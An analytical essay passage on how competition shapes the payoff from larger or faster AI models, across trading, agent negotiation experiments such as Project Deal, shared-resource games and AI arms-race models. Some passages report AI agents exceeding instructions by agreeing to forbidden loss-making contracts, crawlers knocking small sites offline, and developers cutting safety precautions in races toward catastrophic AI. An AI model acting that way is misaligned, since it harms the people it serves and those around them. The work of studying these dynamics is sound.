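Language models are much too slow for these races. In a simulated trading test that *Exstill* cites, a model with 14 billion parameters took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision. Even 0.71 seconds is about 51 million times the 13.9-nanosecond record.

Fast trading still uses AI, usually as a small component of a larger system. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, says AI is most often used in modules that estimate prices, trading volumes or how easy it will be to find a buyer. These modules send their estimates to conventional software, which places the orders. Some firms also use AI to choose which exchange to send an order to. The review does not cover simple, long-established statistical methods, and it says practitioners do not believe generative AI is used directly in trading.

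A somewhat slower model can still help a very fast trading system by forecasting a sensible price range before an opportunity arises and leaving the last step to a fixed rule. Checks on the maximum order size and acceptable price also run outside the AI, so a firm can keep some safeguards without having a large model approve each order.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, broadly agrees about current practice, reporting that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but fully autonomous AI traders are not. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) finds that some European firms use AI in algorithmic trading, but adoption across securities markets is uneven. None of this shows how large the models are, and firms that profit from a trading model have good reason to keep it secret.

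Firms use large language models mainly for slower work. JPMorganChase has made its LLM Suite available to more than 200,000 employees, and Goldman Sachs has a company-wide assistant that uses models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to *Exstill*. FMSB says AI can help with work such as research reports, trade documents and clients' messages. Firms often buy these models, and ESMA found that 81% of the generative AI uses in its survey relied on commercial ones.

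Larger models can be worth using to read news. *Exstill* cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which language models correctly predicted a share's first reaction to a headline on about 90% of portfolio-days (one portfolio on one day). Larger models did better, but the profits shrank as more traders used such models. A firm may therefore want a stronger model than its competitors have, even if it would never use one in its fastest trading system.

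Speed may not always dominate. The AFM says that competitive advantage is shifting from pure speed towards model quality and computing power, and the London measurements are from 2015, so the balance may well have changed. But the AFM calls its study exploratory and gives no figures for this shift. The shift may mostly concern forecasting and the execution of large orders over minutes or hours, where models have more time to compute. Races to trade on an obvious price change could stay just as fast.

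### When the weaker model wins

Suppose a correct decision gains 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a missed opportunity gains nothing. A fast model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it acts in time. A strong model that is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, four times as much.

Now suppose opportunities disappear at random with a half-life of *h*, so half of them are gone after a time *h*, three quarters after 2*h*, and so on. A model with accuracy *a* that takes time *t* to answer earns, on average:

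(2*a* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The first factor is what the model earns if it answers in time, and the second is the chance that it does. The strong model starts with a fourfold advantage, which halves with each half-life *h* of extra delay. The advantage is gone after two half-lives, so the fast model earns more on average whenever the strong one takes more than 2*h* longer to answer. For any other pair of models that both gain on average, the extra delay at which they earn the same is *h* times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's first factor to the fast model's.

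If the fast model answers in 0.1 seconds and the strong one in 2.1 seconds, the difference is 2 seconds, and the two models break even when the half-life is 1 second.

| Half-life of an opportunity | Fast model's average gain | Strong model's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 second | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 seconds | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 minute | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Competitors partly determine the half-life, because opportunities often disappear when someone else takes them. If competitors become faster and the half-life falls from 4 seconds to half a second, a firm should switch from the strong model to the fast one, even though neither model has changed. When firms race for the same obvious opportunity, only the first gets it, so even a delay of a few microseconds can be too long.

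The result depends on how much is lost when the model is wrong. If a wrong decision loses 2 instead of 1, the fast model loses 0.2 on average each time it acts, while the strong one gains 0.7. The fast model should then not act at all, however quickly it answers. But this only restrains users who count the loss. An army that gives little weight to civilian deaths may field a fast, error-prone model that it would find unacceptable if it gave those deaths full weight.

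Acting fast on false information can be expensive too. In April 2025, a false post said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and the gain vanished after the White House denied the rumour. The AFM uses the episode to show how trading models can amplify a false signal, though it doesn't separate their effect from that of human traders.

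*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tests the tradeoff between speed and quality in two simulations, a trading market and the video game Street Fighter. Sacrificing some quality for faster answers could improve results considerably in both, but the best balance differed between them. The paper's method for finding that balance raised the daily trading yield by up to 26.52%. The language models in the trading test take around a second to decide, so the test is a better guide to moderately fast decisions than to the microsecond races in London.

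A user can sometimes use both a large and a small model. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes systems in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. Another option is distillation, which produced the smaller versions of R1. A large model could similarly help train a drone's guidance software before the flight. In such arrangements, competition still favours a small model when it's time to act, but the user may need a large one to prepare it.

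Drone warfare and fast trading both favour small models because speed or numbers matter more than the quality of each decision. An army with thousands of cheap drones can tolerate losing many of them. A trading firm can also tolerate some bad trades, since the average race to trade first is worth £2 and about a fifth of the races in London would have shown a loss one second later. An army with a handful of expensive missiles, or an investor making one large purchase after a month of research, has much more reason to pay for better decisions.

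## Bargaining agents of unequal strength

When a buyer and a seller haggle, a few seconds' delay rarely matters because there is no price until they agree on one. Trading firms, by contrast, race each other to a price that everyone can already see. The outcome of a negotiation depends more on how well each side judges offers and how long it holds out, so a firm has reason to want a better model than the other side's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that Walmart, for example, already uses language-model agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

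### A market in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent, which posted listings and haggled with the other agents in a chat channel. The agents closed deals without asking the people they represented, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

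Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods from only one run, an all-Opus one in which agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until after they filled in a survey.

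In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus closed 2.07 more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average person took part in fewer than six deals per run. It is also the most reliable result, because the models were assigned at random.

Opus got better prices too. Using 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

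The price estimates are less reliable than the deal count. The agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have found more eager buyers rather than bargained better with the same ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect. Instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to haggle hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices.

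The stakes in this market were low, since colleagues were trading cheap objects with money their employer had given them. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth paying for. Random assignment makes the difference in deals hard to dismiss on those grounds, but the experiment doesn't show how Opus would do against another developer's model.

### What both sides gain by upgrading

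The table shows how each side's position changes from a baseline where both use Haiku, assuming that the two price effects are additive and that Opus costs an extra *c* per deal.

| Seller uses | Buyer uses | Seller's change | Buyer's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | 0 | 0 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 − *c* | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 | +$2.45 − *c* |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 − *c* | −$0.23 − *c* |

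The seller gains $2.68 − *c* by upgrading, whatever the buyer uses, and the buyer gains $2.45 − *c*, whatever the seller uses. If *c* is below $2.45, both upgrade and their price gains nearly cancel. The price ends up only 23 cents higher than before, much less than the uncertainty in either estimate. If *c* is also above 23 cents, both sides end up worse off than if they had kept Haiku, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who buys as often as they sell gains nothing on price and still pays the running cost.

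Anthropic doesn't report what the agents cost to run. Claude Opus 5, a later model, costs $25 per million output tokens. At that price, $2.45 buys 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. An agent probably writes far less than that to sell a bike, though failed negotiations and reading other agents' posts also cost money. So *c* is probably well below $2.45, which makes the incentive to upgrade strong but the waste small.

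On a large contract, the cost of running a stronger model would deter hardly anyone. Negotiating a $1 million contract needn't take many more tokens than negotiating the price of a snowboard, and a 1% better price is worth $10,000. Testing a new model before it signs contracts is the more serious cost.

It is less clear whether the two extra deals would also cancel out. That gain would survive everyone upgrading if Opus agents found trades that nobody would otherwise have made, but not if they only got to the best items first. The real all-Opus run closed 186 deals, while the other three runs, one of which was also all Opus, averaged about 199. These counts are weak evidence because runs vary by chance, but they show no sign that trade increased when everyone had Opus.

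The assumption that buyer and seller effects are additive may also be wrong. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated buyer effect. The two groups of buyers may have bought different things, or a weak buyer may lose more to a strong seller than the sum of the two effects implies.

### Model size and the seller's side

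Opus and Haiku may differ in more than size. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested size more directly in *The Automated but Risky Game*, using six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their simulated consumer markets, a buyer's agent with a fixed budget haggled with a seller's agent that knew the wholesale cost of the products, which were real cars, homes and electronics. The larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1.

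The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 points. Zhu and colleagues also compared mismatched pairs with pairs in which both sides used R1. A weaker buyer paid 1–2% more, while a weaker seller got 7–14% less.

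If real shops work like this, merchants have more reason to upgrade their models than customers do. One likely reason the seller's model mattered more is that both agents knew the retail price, so a seller could do well against any buyer by staying close to it. When the agents traded second-hand goods in an office, where there was no retail price, the seller's and buyer's models had almost equal effects. The seller's larger stake in model choice may therefore be specific to shops with price lists.

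OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. A merchant who judged models only by the prices they obtained would have chosen o3 over the more profitable GPT-4.1.

By contrast, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, conclude that better models don't negotiate better. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task settled around $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000. The models also responded poorly when the researchers gave one side a better fallback or more time.

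However, each model bargained only with a copy of itself. Upgrading both sides can't give either an advantage, so this design could not have detected the effect that Anthropic and Zhu et al. measured. The study still gives users reason to doubt that an agent will exploit a strong position.

### When a better model enlarges the total

When the quantity is fixed, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. Many business contracts also set the quantity, and a poor choice of quantity costs both sides money. Liang and Xu studied this kind of contract in 9,840 simulated negotiations. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

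The payment only moves money between the two firms, but the quantity determines their joint profit. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which gives an expected joint profit of about $2,161. An order of 70 units would reduce that by about $111. Orders for high-demand buyers averaged 70.5 units with the weakest of the three model tiers and 77.7 with the strongest.

Overall, the weakest tier captured 91.0% of the available profit, the middle tier 96.4% and the strongest 98.9%. Despite instructions forbidding it, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Most of these contracts came from the two models that don't reason before answering. An automatic check that rejects loss-making contracts would prevent most of this damage without a stronger model, though it wouldn't get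 the user a better share of the profit.

Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the upgrade calculation can be repeated with profits instead of prices. Each row shows averages over 240 negotiations, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Seller uses | Buyer uses | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
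| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

Again, each side does better by upgrading, whatever the other uses. But when both upgrade, their combined total rises by about $102 per deal, or 7%. A firm that buys as often as it sells gains an average of $162 per deal if it alone upgrades and $51 if everyone does. So a little under a third of the gain remains when everyone upgrades, and the rest depends on having a stronger agent than the other side. For such a firm, mutual upgrading is worthwhile if it adds less than $51 per deal in running costs.

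A firm that only buys, however, makes $48 less when both sides use GPT-5.2 than when both use GPT-5-mini. It can't restore the earlier arrangement alone, because switching back to GPT-5-mini while the seller kept GPT-5.2 would leave it with $562 instead of $607.

The larger total also depends on delay doing little to reduce a deal's value. The strongest tier averaged 3.25 rounds to agree, and the weakest 2.75. In the main experiment, each extra round reduced the value of a deal, and once Liang and Xu counted that loss, all three tiers captured between 65% and 68% of the available profit. A round between two agents takes seconds, so delay may matter little unless a manager has to approve every offer.

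Choosing a model by its general capability can also lead to worse deals when the other side's model comes from a different developer. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max made an average of $467 when selling to a GPT-5.2 buyer, while the mid-tier GPT-5-mini made $680. Qwen3-Max tended to make soft offers as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a firm should test the exact pairing of models it expects, which is difficult if it doesn't know which model its counterpart uses.

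In this test, letting GPT-5.2 reason longer mainly shortened the negotiations and did not significantly change how the agents split the profit.

### Whether users notice

People in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the goods they would have ended up with in each run, 17 put their Opus run higher and 11 put their Haiku run higher.

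Anthropic infers that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off, but the survey is only weak evidence for this. If all 28 respondents had answered by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time, so the results are consistent both with nobody noticing and with a fair number noticing. People may also care less about a few dollars than about which items they get. In the real run, for example, an Opus agent bought one man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

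A company that signs thousands of contracts can assign models at random, as Anthropic did, and notice a 2% difference in price, but someone who sells a bike every few years can't. Large firms are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to upgrade, while their customers fall behind without knowing it. Zhu and colleagues worry that consumers with small models on their phones may have to bargain with merchants whose models run in data centres.

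Rules against deceptive messages might not close that gap. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that, among twelve models running simulated businesses, stronger models did not disproportionately send misaligned messages to weaker ones. A strong agent may instead gain its advantage by making better offers and waiting longer.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, which are to offer everyone a basic agent service and to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar capability. Matching agents by capability would remove most of the reason to upgrade for a better price. On the Project Deal figures, a seller who moved to Opus would then meet only Opus buyers and keep 23 cents of the $2.68, before paying for the model. The paper also says that agents could help people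 against online platforms, which already have great power over their users.

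## Better models and worse joint outcomes

When both firms in Liang and Xu's simulated negotiations switched to the stronger model, their combined profit rose by 7%, even though the buyer ended up with less. With more than two competitors, the total can fall if better models make rivals' answers too similar or if each model takes more from a shared resource.

### Three providers and a yes-or-no question

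*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) proves that better models can leave users with more wrong answers. It studies companies competing to supply predictions, not organisations choosing what to deploy. Each provider chooses a predictor, a rule that gives an answer for each user's case, and tries to win as many users as possible. Users go to a provider whose answer is right for them and choose at random if several are right or none is.

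All the providers use the same data representation, meaning the features that a pretrained model extracts from raw data. Companies that adapt the same pretrained model to their own products are in roughly this position. The quality of a representation depends on its Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any single predictor could achieve with it. A better pretrained model lowers the Bayes risk for all the providers.

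In the simplest case, three providers answer a yes-or-no question, and yes is right for 60% of users. Suppose the representation contains no information about which users those are. The best single predictor always answers yes and is wrong for 40% of users, so the Bayes risk is 0.4. If all three providers answered yes, each would get a third of the users, but a provider that switched to no would get the 40% for whom no is right. One provider therefore answers no, and the other two share the remaining 60%. Neither of those two gains by switching to no, because the two providers answering no would then get only 20% each. Every user can now choose a provider whose answer is right for them, so the error rate among users is zero.

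Now suppose a better representation splits the users into two equal groups. In the mostly-no group, no is right for 60%, and in the mostly-yes group, yes is right for 80%. The best single predictor gives each group its more common answer and is wrong for 40% of one and 20% of the other, so the Bayes risk falls to 0.3. Providers still offer both answers to the mostly-no group. In the mostly-yes group, a provider that answered no would win only 20% of the users, less than the third it gets by agreeing with its rivals. All three therefore answer yes, and the users who need a no, a tenth of the total, can't get one. The error rate among users rises from 0 to 10%.

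More generally, a provider benefits from giving the rarer answer when that answer is right for more than 1/*m* of the users, where *m* is the number of providers. The table shows this rule applied to a market where providers cannot tell users apart.

| Error of the best single predictor | Users' error, 2 providers | 3 providers | 5 providers | 10 providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
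| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With three providers, improving the best predictor's error from 40% to 30% greatly raises users' error, and further improvements only partly reverse the increase. With two equally well-known providers, better predictors always help users, but they can harm users if one provider is better known. For example, if 70% of users choose the better-known provider whenever both are right or both are wrong, improving the best predictor's error from 35% to 29% raises users' error from about 11% to 29%.

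Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated markets using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They treated 50,000 images as users and had three to eight providers compete to label them, using features from one of five older image-recognition networks. In a task with two labels and either five or eight providers, users did better with features from AlexNet than from ResNet50, although AlexNet's Bayes risk was higher. With three or four providers, they did better with ResNet50. In a task with ten labels, users did better with ResNet18 than with VGG16 at every market size, although ResNet18's Bayes risk was higher. The networks differ in design as well as size, so the simulations test the effect of feature quality, not parameter count.

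The result depends on users finding out which provider gives them the right answer. If users in the three-provider example chose at random, 47% would get a wrong answer with the uninformative representation and 33% with the better one, so the improvement would help them. Someone choosing a music service can try several and keep the best, but a patient with three conflicting diagnoses is closer to choosing at random. The model also assumes that providers compete only through their predictors, not through prices or better data.

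The result is more relevant where users can check answers. A security team can test whether a reported software flaw is real, so three models that miss different flaws may be more useful than three slightly better ones that miss the same flaws. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same predictor. It arises among Nagaraj and Lee's banks because they buy the same model, and among these providers because agreeing with their rivals wins more users.

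### Seven agents and a scarce resource

Competitors can also interfere with each other when they share a resource with limited capacity. For example, monitors and infusion pumps on a hospital ward may share one wireless channel, and urgent alerts can arrive late if too many devices transmit at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a simplified version of this problem, which concerns deployed agents rather than developers.

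Seven agents ran on six language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, with two of the agents sharing a model. In each round, every agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back, and the resource overloaded if more agents tried than it had room for. An agent scored a point for trying when there was room or for holding back during an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

The language models did not reason about strategy. Each received a string of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next digit. Outside software turned this into a probability *f* that demand would stay within capacity, and the agent then tried with probability

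*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

Here *p* is the agent's disposition, from 1 (follow the forecast) to 0 (do the opposite). If *f* is 70%, an agent with *p* = 1 tries 70% of the time and one with *p* = 0 tries 30% of the time. At *p* = 0.5, an agent tries half the time whatever its language model predicts.

Johnson compared five levels of what he calls sophistication. At the lowest, each agent flips a coin weighted so that its chance of trying equals the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other levels add some or all of learning (small changes to *p*), a mix of different language models, and the ability to form groups. None adds a larger model, so "sophistication" here doesn't mean model size.

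When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the weighted coins caused the fewest overloads. Above that point, the two most sophisticated levels did best and had almost no overloads once capacity passed 60%. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, group formation cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population but raised them by 8.9 points when it was 67%.

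Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. This stops all seven from rushing in together, but a group of three still exceeds the capacity of two. Separate software, not the language models, formed these groups by making agents join others with similar dispositions.

The comparison favours the weighted coins, because Johnson set them using the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents knew. A fair coin uses neither number, so it makes a useful check. These are the exact chances of an overload with seven independent agents:

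| Capacity | Coins weighted to capacity | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip fair coins do worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, so the same crossover appears without any intelligence. At a capacity of 1, their 94% is also close to the 91.5% that Johnson reports for agents that form groups. The coin results can't explain the effect of grouping, but they suggest that the main crossover may come largely from how often agents try. If about half of them try whatever the capacity, they overload a scarce resource and leave a plentiful one partly unused. Johnson notes that when agents form groups, average demand stays at three or four even when there is room for more, so some of the apparent success at high capacity reflects wasted capacity.

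Johnson also reports that some agents benefit greatly from scarcity. At a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, while the resource was overloaded 91.5% of the time. Using the resource wins only in the other 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine tenths of those wins came from correctly holding back. An electric car could therefore win most rounds while rarely charging.

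He advises that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should use diverse agents that learn. A booking system would prevent overloads in both cases, but it isn't always available because some devices lose their connection or need to act before a central system could reply.

### The evidence on larger models

Johnson's claim that larger models do worse rests on a separate study he co-wrote, so that study isn't independent confirmation. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial language models play a similar game but told each agent the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and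 Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by a fair coin flip, the resource would have been overloaded in about 31% of rounds.

Both sets of models did worse than coin flips even with this information, but the difference between large and small models is much less certain. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error, and model size was not the only thing that varied. They also gave agents personalities through a line in the prompt. In three-agent games with large models, the overload rate was 25% when every agent had a cautious personality and 89% when every agent had an optimistic one. A few more optimists among the larger models could produce a 19-point gap, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that such differences may partly explain it.

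Some of the study's figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to try, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model runs in a cluster whose 42 members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 members had never taken part in one, the cluster's average would be above 23%. Unless these figures describe different runs, at least one of them is wrong.

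In the three-agent games, the optimists caused so many overloads because each of them tried about 90% of the time, which was enough even though the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Mori and Johnson suggest instead that capable models interpret the same recent history in the same way and so all try at once. In theory, such correlation makes demand more erratic. If any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the variance of total demand among *N* agents is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they chose independently, or 2.5 times with four agents and a correlation of 0.5.

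*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared the competitiveness of leading models in ten-agent debates and found that it correlated only weakly with general capability. Higher-ranked models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be more competitive, but some mid-ranked models were fairly restrained. These studies don't establish a link between capability and harmful rivalry, though there may well be one.

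### How selfish strategies spread

Users can also make a group worse off by copying whoever is doing best. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three low-cost models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three games, with instructions to serve either the group or the user alone, and then turned the strategies into code. People could inspect the resulting 9,216 programs before using them.

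In the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions double in value, and all the players share the result equally. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back half a unit from their own contribution, so they would gain 0.5 by keeping it. In a group of 64, they would gain 0.97. In the collective risk game, players avoid a disaster if at least half of them contribute. In the common pool game, they harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

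Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. After playing in random groups, users tended to copy the model and instruction of someone with a higher score. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 |
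|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Cooperation lasts longer in small groups partly because of chance. If half the users serve the group, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such users, and their high scores encourage others to copy them. This almost never happens with groups of 64.

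Copying the best scorers also moved users towards a model that was worse for all of them. In the public goods game with groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions spread to 65% of users, while the selfish version of Gemini reached only 16%. Yet when each model played only against itself, selfish GPT strategies produced nearly the worst possible outcome, and selfish Gemini strategies still cooperated enough to do fairly well.

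The experiment doesn't compare large and small models. The programs also can't communicate or identify who cooperated, and the users care only about their scores, so the results are better evidence of which way competition pushes than of what would happen in a real market. But something similar has already happened on a small scale. Willis and colleagues note that AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting sites with requests and took them offline.

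### When private and joint gains part

Suppose an upgrade gains its user *g*, after paying for the model, and costs each of the other *n* − 1 users *h*. Each user has a reason to upgrade whenever *g* is positive. If they all do, each ends up with

*g* − (*n* − 1) × *h*

This is negative when *h* is greater than *g*/(*n* − 1). If the upgrade is worth $30 to its user, a group of four is worse off only if it costs each of the others more than $10. In a group of 64, a cost of 48 cents each is enough, and harm that small is easy to overlook.

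Harm may also begin only when the group reaches a limit. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes systems in which no agent could pass a threshold alone but all of them together do, after which further effort works against their own goals. For example, a channel that can carry 10 units can handle three devices sending 3 units each. If better software leads each device to send 4, the total reaches 12 and the channel overloads, though any one device could safely send 4 units alone.

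An upgrade can also help the other users, in which case *h* is negative. For example, one bank's model may find flaws in software that the other banks also use. Banks may then spend too little on better models, because each pays the full cost of its upgrade but gets only part of the benefit.

A buyer who tests a model in isolation can estimate *g* but not *h*. A hospital would have to run all of a ward's devices on one channel to find out whether a better monitor delays alerts from the other devices.

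## Arms-race models and a laboratory test

In arms-race models, an actor knows that a precaution lowers the risk of disaster but skips it to stay ahead. This is more deliberate than buying a better monitor that happens to delay another device's alerts. Most of these models are about developers, so they need some adapting before they apply to a hospital or an army.

### The leader's lead and the follower's enmity

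*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so complete precautions lower the score by one point, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

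A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile when

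*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

(Strictly, a less safe outcome is also possible when enmity is below 1. If the leader expected the follower to cut its safety further than makes sense, the leader would have to cut its own to match. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest outcome, which is reasonable because a follower that carried out such a threat and won would be worse off than if it had lost.)

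The table shows what happens with a lead of 0.2, which is worth a fifth of complete precautions.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | just under 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | cannot overtake |

At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing by losing, so it would accept a 99% chance of disaster in return for a 1% chance of success. The leader can stop it only by being so reckless that the follower couldn't catch up even if it took no precautions.

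Enmity covers not only hatred but also the ordinary case in which the winner takes the market and the loser gets little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any extreme profits to good causes. If developers pledge half and value the donated money as highly as their own, their effective enmity halves. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If they regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety would rise only to 0.32.

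### More teams and more information

A team in a real race may not know how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and compare three cases. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* is 2, which makes the largest possible lead worth twice as much as complete precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
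|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about their positions. Such a team can only guess whether cutting a precaution will change the result. If it cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n* among *n* teams. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). A team that knows it is nearly level with a rival has a much stronger reason to cut, because a small cut could decide the race.

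More teams make the race more dangerous for a related reason. With five teams instead of two, each team is less likely to win, so it loses less on average by cutting safety. The top two teams are also closer together, with an average gap of 0.33 instead of 0.67 when *μ* is 2.

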